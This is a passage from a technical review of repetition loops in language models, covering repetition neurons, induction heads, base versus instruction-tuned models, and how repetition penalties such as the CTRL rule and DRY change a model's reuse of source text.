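Each layer also contains a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons, each of which produces one number, its activation, for every token. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active during loops. They used four base models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters, including a Pythia model, and collected 1,000 looping texts from each. For each neuron, they measured how much its average activation rose from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the 30 tokens after. Only a few neurons showed a large increase. Most of these were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers.

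Hiraoka and Inui then set these neurons to zero in 100 new looping texts, starting where the repetition began. This removed the loop from up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings. Raising the neurons' activation in 100 texts without loops caused loops more effectively than raising the activation of random neurons, although that also caused many.

One of the new loops resembles copying from a source. Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sink drains when Hiraoka and Inui raised the neurons' activation. It finished its current sentence, reproduced a sentence from before the intervention, and then kept alternating between the two. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying of earlier text in general, but Hiraoka and Inui didn't test whether the neurons affect how much of a source text a model reuses.

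Hiraoka and Inui saw no strong alignment between the layers containing these neurons and those containing induction heads in Pythia and Llama, though the layers partly coincided in Gemma. If the neurons simply acted on what induction heads detect, we would expect the two to be in neighbouring layers.

Doan and colleagues found that removing repetition neurons harms performance less in the middle layers than in the late ones. Removing 250 of these neurons from the last fifth of the layers reduced loops by up to 40%, but also lowered accuracy on patterned sequences by 38 to 68 points. Removing 250 from the middle layers also reduced loops, and lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. In a translation test, the middle-layer removal lowered BLEU, a standard quality score out of 100, by less than one point, while the late-layer removal lowered it by up to 12.

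Loops can therefore decrease while the model still uses its context almost as well as before. This is the most direct evidence that looping and context use are partly separate, because it comes from changing the model rather than only observing it. But the experiment tested labelling letter patterns and translating, which are different from quoting an article, and nobody has repeated it with a copying score.

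### When copying appears in pretraining

Lv and colleagues studied how a model learns to copy by training a Llama-style model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens and testing it at intervals. Each test prompt contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to produce the next 6 tokens of that sequence. Because the tokens were random, knowledge of language did not help.

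The model's general prediction error levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but the model still copied poorly at 10 billion. At 15 billion, its copying accuracy jumped. Lv and colleagues compare this to "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to handle new cases long after it has fitted its training data. When they halved or doubled the number of texts per training step, the jump still came after about 38,000 steps, even though the model had seen half or twice as many tokens by then. So two base models with similar prediction errors can differ greatly in their ability to copy.

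Spontaneous loops may develop earlier in training than induced ones. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), which summarizes further results by Mahaut and Franzon, induced loops depend on a specialized circuit that develops late in training, while spontaneous loops appear very early and have no circuit of their own. They occur when attention collapses onto tokens with little information, such as line breaks. If so, a model early in training could loop heavily but be unable to copy a sentence from its prompt.

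The training text may influence both behaviours. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites evidence that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. According to the paper, the dispute over whether loops come from the data or from the trained network is unresolved because experiments that manipulate the data have covered only a few models and training recipes.

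### Copying in place of the correct answer

A model's ability to copy doesn't determine how often it will copy when something else would be better. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which copying gives the wrong answer. Its prompts define endings for made-up words. For instance, "big" might add "-or", "one" "-um" and "many" "-nak". The prompt shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um" and asks for "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

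Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models. They also checked how often the correct answer ranked first among four possible combinations, where guessing would give 25%.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Copied answer's share of the two probabilities | Correct answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 91%, 75%, 73%, 83%, 80% | 3%, 5%, 12%, 3%, 7% |
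| OLMo-2 | 1B, 7B, 13B | 58%, 21%, 16% | 11%, 69%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 86%, 49%, 10%, 2% | 1%, 17%, 83%, 95% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 50%, 9%, 1%, 0% | 34%, 86%, 99%, 100% |
| Gemma-3 | 4B | 9% | 84% |

Within OLMo-2 and the two Qwen families, larger models favoured the copied answer less. Pythia showed no such trend, and its 12-billion-parameter version favoured copying far more than a Qwen3 model one-seventh its size. In free generation, Pythia-12B produced the copied form in 47% of cases and the correct one in 3%.

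Yang and colleagues also tested saved versions of several models from different stages of training. They blocked the model's attention either to the nearest example's ending or to the word in the question that called for a different ending. Early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, the example had more influence on the answer. The question word became more influential between 336 and 630 billion tokens, long before the model answered better than chance. This never happened in Pythia, whose training ended at 300 billion tokens. That may have been too soon, though two other models did not change this way even after 1.3 and 5 trillion tokens.

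Extra training can quickly reverse the preference. Yang and colleagues continued pretraining another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, and replaced 3% of the text with artificial documents that define endings and then use them. Within 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share fell from 82% to almost zero, while the model's error on ordinary text hardly changed.

Yang and colleagues suppressed copying in Pythia-2.8B by replacing the output of its 16 strongest induction heads at the answer position with output from unrelated prompts. The model's accuracy at reproducing combinations shown in the prompt fell from 81% to 56%. The share of cases in which it wrote the missing combination rose only from 5% to 11%, so copying less does not necessarily make a model better at composing its own answers.

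### Why a loop rate can't replace a reuse rate

Induction heads and repetition neurons link looping to copying from context, but the link may be weak. Spontaneous loops in Pythia use many heads that induced loops hardly use, and in Llama the middle-layer neurons affect loops much more than they affect the use of context. Two models could therefore loop equally often but reuse a source to very different degrees, or reuse it to the same degree but loop at very different rates.

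One theory derives both looping and the use of context from a single property of attention. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that, in very long contexts, a head's output comes to depend only on the current token and on overall statistics of the text. If the next token depends only on the current one, greedy decoding must loop as soon as any token recurs, because the same token always has the same successor. The paper uses the same property to explain how a model infers a linear rule from examples in its prompt. But to copy verbatim, a model must track which word followed which, and under this theory attention discards that kind of detail. So even if the theory is right, it doesn't connect looping with verbatim copying.

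Only two Pythia sizes appear in both Mahaut and Franzon's loop counts and Yang and colleagues' copying test, too few to test for a correlation between looping and copying. The 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions looped after 82.5% and 83.1% of the openings, and the copied answer's share was 75% and 83%, respectively. The copied item was also a single word ending, not a passage from an article.

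The experiments on loops also used mostly small base models. Mahaut and Franzon chose small and medium models because these repeat themselves more, and the largest model in the ablation studies had 13 billion parameters. Finding out whether post-training changes looping and source reuse by similar amounts requires measuring both in the same pair of models.

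## Llama, OLMo and Pythia: base and chat versions under the same decoding

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) measured repetition, but not source reuse, in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Their main experiments used greedy decoding for both, so decoding settings can't explain a difference in repetition between the two.

The experiments were meant to test the idea that a model falls back on repeating itself when it runs out of things it knows. On this view, making up a false answer is another fallback, but one that requires a more capable model.

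### Asking for 25 planets

Ivgi and colleagues collected 95 questions that each have at most 15 well-known answers, but their prompts asked for 25. One prompt is "The following 25 planets are in our solar system:", followed by "1." to start the list. There are eight planets, so the model has to fill the other 17 places with something else.

A program labelled each answer as correct, repeated (already given by the model) or hallucinated (made up). Ivgi and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the program had read and labelled more than 95% of them correctly.

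In one output, the model named the eight planets and then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which are dwarf planets and asteroids. It filled the remaining 12 places by repeating the last four names in varying order. That makes eight correct answers, five incorrect ones and 12 repeats. After the 25th answer, the model wrote the prompt's sentence again, restarted the list at Mercury and kept repeating itself indefinitely.

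The study's figures include only the 12 repeated names. Their order varies and each has a new number in front of it, so they aren't strictly a loop. The real loop begins after the 25th answer, where the labelling has ended. Ivgi and colleagues also read what models wrote after leaving a list, and almost always found the same content again, more text in a fixed template, or a new list in the same format. The figures therefore probably understate how much of a base model's full output is repetition.

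The loop in this example also contains a sentence from the prompt, so it would raise a copying score that compares the output with the whole prompt.

Ivgi and colleagues also used three sets of prompts besides the main one. The first has 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia, and the second has the same questions with made-up names, such as a nonexistent manga artist. The third asks for biographies of 125 people and other subjects, from very famous to very obscure. They also searched the outputs for recited training text by looking up runs of 8 and 16 tokens in an index of large text collections. They found no match longer than a few tokens, so recitation doesn't complicate these results.

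### Fewer repeats and more made-up answers after tuning

On both sets of real list questions, the instruction-tuned models on average repeated fewer answers and made up more than their base versions did. The change was much larger in OLMo and Meta's Llama 2 than in Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia. Ivgi and colleagues note that Dolly had received less tuning than the others.

Tuned models may repeat less partly because they stop earlier. If a tuned model ends its answer after 13 items, the program counts the other 12 places as missing. If the model in the planets example had stopped there, with the same 13 answers, its repeats would have fallen from 12 to zero and its made-up answers would have stayed at five. Stopping early can't add made-up answers, so the rise in made-up answers shows that tuning also changed what the models wrote before they stopped.

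Some tuned models also failed to stop at times, leaving the list format more often than their base versions did and continuing the same sentence or paragraph until they reached the length limit.

Ivgi and colleagues excluded the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because its base model almost always produced extremely poor text. The chat version of the same size worked well, so they suspected a fault in the published base model. If they had included this size, the fault would have looked like a benefit of tuning.

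*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, from earlier in 2024, similarly found that the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 repeated itself much less than the base version, even under greedy decoding. It suggests the same cause as Li and colleagues, which is that the tuning data contains little repetition.

The chat version's probabilities also had much lower entropy, meaning they were concentrated on fewer tokens, so the choice of decoding method affected its output less. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 60% in the base model and 95% in the chat model. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling then changes 40% of the base model's choices at such steps but only 5% of the chat model's. A researcher who raises the temperature for both models to prevent loops will therefore mostly change the base model's output.

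An instruction-tuned model can repeat whole sentences less than its base version and still reuse sentence structures more. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares how often eight pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families reuse recent sentence structures. The tuned model had the higher rate in every pair; the smallest increase was from 16.7% to 18.9% and the largest from 16.3% to 25.7%. These are raw rates, and according to the paper's title, the tuned models don't exceed humans in "conditional reuse", a stricter measure. A copying score with a short minimum length might count some of the repeated structures as copying, because they often share function words.

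Apart from any effect of tuning, model families also differ in how often they produce degenerate text. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found such text, often with long repeated phrases, in 1.9% of outputs from DeepSeek models and 10.3% of those from Qwen models. Comparing a base model from one family with a chat model from another would mix this difference with the effect of post-training.

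### Larger models and longer training

Pythia is the best family for studying size because all its versions were trained on the same data in the same way. Larger versions gave more correct answers and more made-up ones, and repeated themselves less. OLMo and Llama 2 showed the same trend. On questions about invented names, which have no correct answer, the share of made-up answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in the larger ones. None of the models declined to answer.

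To test whether asking for 25 answers caused the repeats, Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompts, so that the example about the Olympic rings became "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:". Repeated answers still averaged 16.4 per question in small Pythia models and 9.7 in large ones, while made-up answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

This seems to conflict with Mahaut and Franzon's result that Pythia looped about equally often with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. But Mahaut and Franzon counted loops in freely continued text, whereas Ivgi and colleagues looked only at the first 25 answers. A larger model may take longer to start looping. If so, the measured benefit of size would depend on output length.

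Longer pretraining had a similar effect to greater size. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia mostly repeated answers. Later checkpoints of the same model repeated themselves less and gave more answers that were correct and more that were made up. Ivgi and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and in two sizes of OLMo. A base model's tendency to repeat therefore depends on its training length as well as its size, so two base models of equal size may need separate measurements.

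### What a higher temperature changes

Ivgi and colleagues next sampled five answers per question from Pythia-12B on the 95 questions, at increasing temperatures. Repeats declined as the temperature rose, but made-up answers became more common and correct ones rarer. They explain the loss of correct answers with an example in which the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 51%. Greedy decoding always picks that token, while sampling misses it almost half the time.

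The same trend appeared in smaller Pythia models, and also under top-p sampling as p increased. At a temperature of 0.5, models still repeated themselves, and the differences between small and large models resembled those under greedy decoding.

When a model writes from a source text, sampling could affect its copying score in two ways. It might break a loop and so remove repeated copies of a sentence, or it might interrupt a faithful quotation partway through, just as it skips a correct answer. Interrupting a quotation lowers the score even though the model hasn't become better at paraphrasing.

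Ivgi and colleagues argue that sampling must eventually break a loop. If every token in the loop has a probability of 99%, the model will draw a different one after 100 tokens on average at a temperature of 1. At lower temperatures it takes much longer. If one other token has the remaining 1%, a temperature of 0.5 cuts its probability to about 1 in 9,800, so the model has only a 3% chance of leaving the loop within 300 tokens. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excludes that token entirely. The argument is correct for sampling from all tokens, but it is little reassurance for the settings many studies use.

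### Base models rarely stop

A chat model normally finishes with an end token, which makes the software stop generating text. Base models often learn from sequences of a fixed length, and according to Ivgi and colleagues they generally keep writing until they reach the length limit, without producing an end token. The instruction-tuned versions of these models were more likely to end an answer early.

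Longer outputs alone can make a base model loop more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model and a chat model each have a 0.2% chance of starting a loop at every token and never leave a loop once it has started. If the chat model stops after 150 tokens and the base model continues to a limit of 500, a loop will occur in 26% of the chat model's outputs and 63% of the base model's. The base model's loops also have more room to grow, so they take up a larger share of its output.

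A loop can in turn make stopping less likely. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) studied GPT-2 models fine-tuned on short stories and found that the end token became less and less probable as a phrase repeated. This qualifies the earlier finding that looping text is highly probable. Each repeat may be the most probable choice at its step, but the complete text must also contain the end token, which has become very improbable, so a looping text that ends may have a low probability overall.

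Some of the difference in stopping between base and chat models may be easy to remove. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) combines a base model with a few handwritten rules that adjust the scores of certain tokens, including one that raises the probability of the end token. If a base model looped less with such a rule, the difference in looping between it and its chat version would partly reflect when the two models stop, rather than how strongly each favours repeats.

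*Suri* (2024) compares several models on long writing tasks and counts outputs in which a run of words occurs at least three times. Mistral-Instruct had the fewest such outputs, which the paper suggests may be because it wrote the shortest texts. But two other instruction-tuned models also wrote short texts and still repeated themselves more often than models that *Suri* had trained to write at length. In those trained models, the share of repeated five-word runs didn't increase after the first 2,048 tokens. A model therefore has more opportunity to loop in a longer output, but doesn't necessarily do so.

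*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* counts a reasoning model's output as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. The threshold is 10 for ordinary instruction-tuned models because their responses are shorter. Twenty consecutive copies of a 30-token sentence take up 600 tokens, so a response of a few hundred tokens could loop on such a sentence without meeting the stricter criterion.

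A score that pools all tokens also gives longer outputs more weight, so a few very long ones can dominate it. *CASTILLO* (2025), a collection of outputs for studying response length, contains 956 degenerate ones, which often ran to the maximum length. They came from 11 of the 13 models tested, but one Llama model with a billion parameters produced more than 40% of them.

### How variety falls with length

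Repetition often builds up before a model begins to repeat whole sentences. To track this, Ivgi and colleagues divided the number of different tokens in a text by its total number of tokens:

diversity = number of different tokens / total number of tokens

A text that never repeats a token scores 1. Human writing scores lower because words such as "the" recur. Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and almost never below 0.6. Biographies by the weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, so more than half of their tokens were repeats. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did slightly better, but its diversity also kept falling as the text grew.

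The diversity measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of repetition. One biography of the actress Elsa Pataky began with mostly correct facts, then gave made-up ones, restated her films and series in slightly different words, and finally repeated earlier sentences exactly. Only the exact repetition is a loop, but the restating also lowers diversity.

The measure is also only comparable between texts of the same length. In the invented example of the 400-token output, suppose the first 100 tokens include 75 different ones, for a score of 0.75. The loop adds 300 tokens that all repeat earlier ones, so the score drops to 0.19. If the chat model stops after 100 tokens with a score of 0.75, the two models' scores are very different, even though their first 100 tokens were equally varied.

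### Is repetition a response to uncertainty?

The best evidence for the fallback explanation is the order of answers within a list. Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then made-up ones and then repeats. All 14 models that Ivgi and colleagues tested produced an order that was very unlikely to be random. Some of this order is unavoidable, because a model can't repeat an answer it hasn't given yet. But a model could make up an answer first and recall a true one later, and this rarely happened.

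The order doesn't establish the cause, however. As the list grows, the model has fewer answers left to recall, but the context also contains more answers to copy. The self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues describe would make repeats accumulate towards the end even if the model could still recall many other answers. The comparisons between models have a similar weakness, since a larger or tuned model differs from a smaller or untuned one in much more than the facts it has learned.

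Models also don't appear uncertain when they loop. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) searched for passages that models write with high confidence and found that looping text had surprisingly low perplexity. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty may exist inside the model without appearing in its final scores, because repeated tokens receive very high scores once the model has fallen back on repetition. This is possible, but it means that high confidence during a loop can't count as evidence against their explanation.

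The steps just before the first repeat would be a better test. If the explanation is right, the model's probabilities should be more spread out there than before a new answer. Other researchers could check this because the code published with *From Loops to Oops* records the five most probable tokens and their log-probabilities at every step.

A model can repeat text without lacking knowledge. Mahaut and Franzon induced loops in Pythia just by putting the same sentence into the prompt twice. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified features in Qwen models, which are recurring patterns of internal activity, that rose sharply when a model began to repeat itself endlessly. Strengthening these features increased repetition, and suppressing them reduced it. The same features were active when a model repeated a user's question on request or reproduced the options of a multiple-choice question, although the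 researchers had expected such harmless repetition to involve other features. Neither task requires the model to recall a missing fact.

The same features might therefore also promote quoting from a prompt, although *Qwen-Scope* doesn't show how strongly they affect reuse of a long source text.

The fallback explanation and self-reinforcement could both be right if a lack of knowledge leads to the first repeat and self-reinforcement then keeps the loop going. This would fit Mahaut and Franzon's description of repetition as a copying skill that models learn in training and may later fall back on when they are uncertain. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* treats the two explanations as complementary.

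If this is right, a source text might delay looping by supplying facts that the model would otherwise have to recall. A base model might then write sensibly until it has used up the article's material, and then start to loop. The experiments described here don't test this prediction. Ivgi and colleagues studied uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. They left for future research the uncertainty that arises when many continuations are equally acceptable, which is mostly the kind involved in writing an essay from an article. They also say that their study doesn't cover whether a model stays faithful to information in its prompt.

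They say they also left out repetition penalties, which many applications use. In the list experiment, a penalty strong enough to block every repeat would force the model to stop, change the subject or give new answers. Judging by the temperature experiment, many of the new answers would probably be made up.

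## One repetition penalty, different effects on different models

Ivgi and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their experiments, but a researcher who sees a base model loop will probably try one. Most programs for running language models set the penalty with a single number, θ, where 1 changes nothing and higher values penalize repetition more strongly.

Giving a base model and its chat version the same θ may not make the comparison fair, because the effect of θ depends partly on a property of each model that has no influence on its ordinary output. In some programs, the penalty can also discourage reuse of the source text, as in the invented 400-token example.

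### Dividing a token's score

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the penalty in their paper on the CTRL language model. To avoid the loops of greedy decoding without the wrong answers that sampling can introduce, they decoded greedily but divided the logit of every token generated so far by θ. They found that a θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance between truthful text and little repetition, provided the model's probabilities were reliable enough.

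With θ = 1.2, a logit of 12 drops to 10, which cuts the token's odds against any unpenalized token by a factor of about 7. But dividing a negative logit has the opposite effect. It raises −12 to −10 and makes the repeat more likely. In December 2019, Hugging Face, the company behind the popular Transformers library, noted that CTRL's logits were rarely negative but that GPT-2's tended to be. The original rule would therefore often have encouraged GPT-2 to repeat itself. The library's developers changed the rule to the form that is now standard:

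new logit = z / θ if z ≥ 0

new logit = z · θ if z < 0

Here z is the logit of a token that has already occurred. With θ = 1.2, a logit of −12 now becomes −14.4. A token that has occurred fifty times gets the same penalty as one that has occurred once.

The penalty applies to a repeated token regardless of why it repeats. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) point out in *LZ Penalty* that a strong penalty keeps the model from using tokens that every text needs, such as spaces and periods. If the penalty also covers tokens in the prompt, a source text of a few hundred words will penalize most common English words before the model writes anything.

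### Subtracting a constant or blocking a phrase

A presence penalty subtracts a constant, α, from the logit of any token that has already occurred. A frequency penalty subtracts α once for each occurrence. The inference program vLLM accepts values of α between −2 and 2 for both.

N-gram blocking is stricter. If a token would complete a run of n tokens that has already occurred, the software sets its logit to minus infinity, which gives it zero probability. Hugging Face's Transformers documentation, *Utilities for Generation*, warns that blocking repeated two-token runs in an article about New York might allow the city's name to appear only once.

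### Whether the source text counts

Keskar and colleagues defined their penalty over generated tokens. Current programs differ in whether they also include the prompt, and so the source text.

| Rule | New logit of an affected token | Does the prompt count? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty | z / θ or z · θ, depending on sign | Yes in vLLM; yes by default in Transformers |
| Presence penalty | z − α | No in vLLM |
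| Frequency penalty | z − α · (number of occurrences) | No in vLLM |
| N-gram blocking | minus infinity | Yes in Transformers |

These answers apply to decoder-only models, which read the prompt and their own output as one continuous text. Most current language models are decoder-only.

Hugging Face illustrates the difference with a small version of GPT-2 and the prompt "I'm not going to". Without a penalty, the model adds "be able to do that" and then repeats itself almost word for word. With θ = 1.1, the second sentence begins "I'll just have to go out". When the penalty ignores the prompt, the second sentence begins "I'm going to have to go through", which reuses the prompt's wording. This shows that including the prompt in the penalty can by itself determine whether the model reuses a phrase from it, though one example doesn't measure the size of the effect. In Transformers, excluding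 the prompt requires a few extra lines of code, so a researcher who only sets θ will penalize the source text too.

N-gram blocking can determine the result in advance. Suppose a researcher prevents the model from repeating any four-token run, including those in the prompt, which contains the source. The output then can't contain four consecutive tokens of the source, so Pham and colleagues' copy share, which requires matches of at least five words, will be zero or nearly zero. Grusky and colleagues' coverage could still be high because it counts single words.

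Transformers also has an option with the opposite effect, `encoder_repetition_penalty`, which raises the scores of tokens from the prompt. Its name is easily confused with that of the ordinary penalty. The option is meant to reduce made-up content in tasks such as summarization. In Hugging Face's example, the prompt mentions Alice and Bob and asks for the name of a third member. Without the option, the model answers that the name was not mentioned. With it set to 1.2, the model answers "Bob" and then repeats the sentence.

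Default settings also differ between programs. Ollama, which runs models on personal computers, applies a penalty of 1.1 unless the user changes it. By default, llama.cpp applies its penalty only to the last 64 tokens, so once the output is longer than that, the penalty no longer covers the source text. Readers therefore can't tell from "θ = 1.1" alone in a methods section whether the penalty acted on reuse of the source.

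### The arbitrary zero point

The same θ can affect two models differently even when they run in the same program with the same prompt. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, traced this to the zero point of the logits. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Training adjusts logits only through those probabilities, so it doesn't fix where zero lies. But the repetition penalty depends on each logit's sign and its distance from zero.

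Suppose the next word of a source sentence has already occurred and has a logit of 20, while its only rival, a synonym that hasn't occurred yet, has a logit of 17. With θ = 1.2, the penalty lowers the source word's logit to 16.7, below the synonym's. A second model gives the same probabilities, but all its logits are 18 lower. The penalty lowers its source word's logit only from 2 to 1.67, still well above the synonym's −1.

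| Logit of source word | Logit of unseen synonym | Source word after the penalty | Probability of source word, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 16.7 | 95%, 42% |
| 2 | −1 | 1.67 | 95%, 94% |
| −20 | −23 | −24 | 95%, 27% |

The three models in this table would be indistinguishable without the repetition penalty, but with it, greedy decoding copies the source word in one model and paraphrases in the other two.

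If the synonym had also occurred, the penalty would apply to both words. In the first row, their scores would drop to 16.7 and 14.2, and the source word would stay ahead. The penalty therefore favours words that appear in neither the source nor the output so far. A penalized model may seem to paraphrase more only because the decoding rule prevented it from using the source's words.

Hollows gives the general condition for the most common case, in which the penalized token has a positive logit z and the best unpenalized rival lies g below it. The penalty reverses their order if

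g < z · (1 − 1/θ)

With z = 20 and θ = 1.2, the right side is 3.33, which is more than the gap of 3. To test the formula, Hollows had StarCoder2-7B, a code-writing model, complete 164 programming problems with θ between 1.1 and 1.5. At the 48,919 positions that met its assumptions, the formula predicted almost perfectly whether the penalty would change the greedy choice. The penalty changed the choice at 27,720 of these positions, always to the runner-up.

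This condition also determines how confident a model must be to keep copying. A source token with a logit of 20 remains more probable than the best unseen alternative only if, before the penalty, it was at least 6 times as probable for θ = 1.1, 28 times for θ = 1.2, and about 100 times for θ = 1.3. The model will often still copy near-certain words, such as the second half of a name, but will often replace words that have a plausible synonym.

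### How much real models differ

Hollows recorded the logits of five models while they generated text. The last column of the table below, calculated from these logits, shows how many times more probable a typical top token must be than an unseen token to stay ahead of it at θ = 1.2.

| Model | Share of seen tokens with positive logits | Median of the highest logit | Required factor at θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
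| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 17% | −161.4 | about 100 trillion |
| GPT-2 Large | 52% | 13.3 | 9 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 78% | 18.8 | 23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88% | 19.7 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 95% | 24.8 | 62 |

The smallest GPT-2 is an extreme case. Its highest logit is sometimes far below zero and sometimes far above it, so the median does not show how widely the values vary. Among the other four models, the required factor still varies almost sevenfold.

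Differences between models could have other causes, so Hollows also ran each model twice, with 5 added to every logit in one run and 5 subtracted in the other. The models were the two GPT-2 versions, Pythia-2.8B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Each model continued 200 short Wikipedia openings for 200 tokens each, using greedy decoding. Without a penalty, the two runs of each model were identical. With a repetition penalty of θ = 1.3, they differed at 58% of positions for the smallest GPT-2 and at 92% to 96% for the other models. A presence penalty of 1 produced no differences, because subtracting a constant has the same effect wherever the logits' zero point is.

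These percentages overstate how often the shift changes an individual choice, because once two texts diverge, almost all their later tokens differ anyway. The position of the first difference is more informative. In four of the five models, the runs differed for all 200 openings, and the median first difference came between the 4th and 10th tokens. For the smallest GPT-2, they differed for 180 openings, with a median first difference at the 62nd token.

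Hollows also measured how improbable the penalized text was to the unpenalized model. For GPT-2 Large with θ = 1.3, the figure was 235 nats (natural-logarithm units of log-probability) over 200 tokens. It fell to 57 when Hollows shifted the logits by their median highest value before applying the penalty. The shift left the model's unpenalized probabilities unchanged, but it turned the same setting from a strong intervention into a fairly mild one.

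### The Qwen2.5-7B pair

The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B are the only base and post-trained pair in this experiment, and both differed at 92% of positions. The penalty may still affect them differently, because the 92% shows that both are sensitive to a shift of their logits but doesn't show where the logits lie without one. Both could reach 92% even if one version's typical top logits were near 25 and the other's near 10. The paper doesn't give the zero point of either version, so it doesn't show whether post-training moved it.

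Post-training starts from the base model's weights and may leave the zero point almost unchanged, but nothing in the training objective is designed to keep it there. A researcher with access to the weights can record both models' logits during generation, as Hollows did for the five models in the table.

An easier test is to repeat the comparison with a constant added to all of one model's logits. The constant can't change what the model would write without a penalty. If adding it changes the copying gap between the models, part of the measured gap comes from the zero point of the logits.

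### Matching the strength between models

One remedy is to apply the penalty to log-probabilities, which don't depend on the logits' zero point. Every log-probability is zero or negative, so the rule always multiplies by θ, and the token's probability p becomes p to the power of θ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. With this version, Hollows found no difference between the shifted runs. In Transformers, the same penalty setting applies this version in beam search but the ordinary version in greedy decoding and sampling.

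This version is much weaker at the same θ. For each model, Hollows searched for the θ that reduced repetition (the share of generated tokens that had already occurred) as much as an ordinary penalty of 1.1. The required value was 1.74 for GPT-2 Large, 2.51 for Pythia-2.8B, 5.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.63 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For the smallest GPT-2, no value up to 10 was enough.

A search can fail because the model gives some tokens very high probability. The exponent would have to exceed 458 for a token with a probability of 1% to overtake one with 99%. In the smallest GPT-2's loops, the necessary exponents were in the thousands. A penalty of this kind may therefore have no effect on such a loop, yet still change less certain choices elsewhere in the text.

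These values match two penalty rules within one model rather than matching two models. But they vary so much that no single conversion factor could work. A match also may not carry over to other kinds of text. Hollows found the value of 6.63 on 16 fixed prose openings. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote code, that value lowered the share of repeated tokens only from 61.8% to 52.4%, while the ordinary penalty lowered it to 49.2%.

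A researcher comparing a base and a chat model would also have to choose between matching θ and matching loop rates. The researcher could raise the base model's θ until it loops no more often than the chat model. But if the penalty also applies to words in the prompt, the higher θ would discourage the base model more strongly than the chat model from using the source's words, so their copying would be compared under different penalties.

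### Damage to text that must repeat

The clearest evidence that ordinary penalties can prevent necessary repetition comes from structured data. In Hollows, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote records for 200 real-world specifications in JSON, which requires repeating the same braces, commas and quotation marks. Without a penalty, 97% of the records were valid. This fell to 95.5% with θ = 1.1 and to 23% with θ = 1.3, where the records that were still valid mostly came from specifications that required almost no content.

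In llama.cpp, applying the penalty to fewer recent tokens reduced the share of valid records. At θ = 1.3, it fell from 29% in the main test to 12% with the default window of 64 tokens, which concentrated the penalty on the symbols the format needed most. A short window may therefore avoid penalizing a distant source text but still damage the output.

Milder penalties can also do harm. On the 164 programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 59% without a penalty and 47% with θ = 1.1.

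A verbatim quotation is like a JSON record in that only one token is correct at each step and most of its tokens have already occurred. But prose usually allows other wordings, so a penalized model will tend to paraphrase where a program would fail. Hollows didn't test copying from a source.

### Penalizing only the continuation of an earlier span

DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") is a newer rule that does not penalize single repeated words. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compares it with older penalties. Weidmann invented DRY, so this is not an independent evaluation.

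For each candidate token, DRY looks for an earlier place in the context where the same token followed the same words. Let n be the number of tokens that match immediately before it. If n is at least L, the new logit is

z − λ · β^(n − L)

In the main experiments, L was 2, λ was 0.8 and β was 1.75. The reduction is 0.8 after two matching tokens, 2.5 after four, 7.5 after six, 23 after eight and 70 after ten. Some tokens, such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks, interrupt the matching so that the rule doesn't disrupt layout or speaker labels.

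Weidmann and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on nine kinds of prompts. The models generated up to 256 tokens at a temperature of 1. The main measure was the share of steps at which the new token continued an earlier span of at least four tokens. The table also gives the share for spans of at least eight tokens and distinct-4, a measure of variety based on four-token sequences.

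| Method | Continues 4 or more tokens | Continues 8 or more tokens | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.4% | 6.9% | 0.958 |
| Repetition penalty (average of θ = 1.1 and 1.2) | 8.3% | 4.7% | 0.969 |
| Presence penalty, α = 0.5 | 11.2% | 6.4% | 0.959 |
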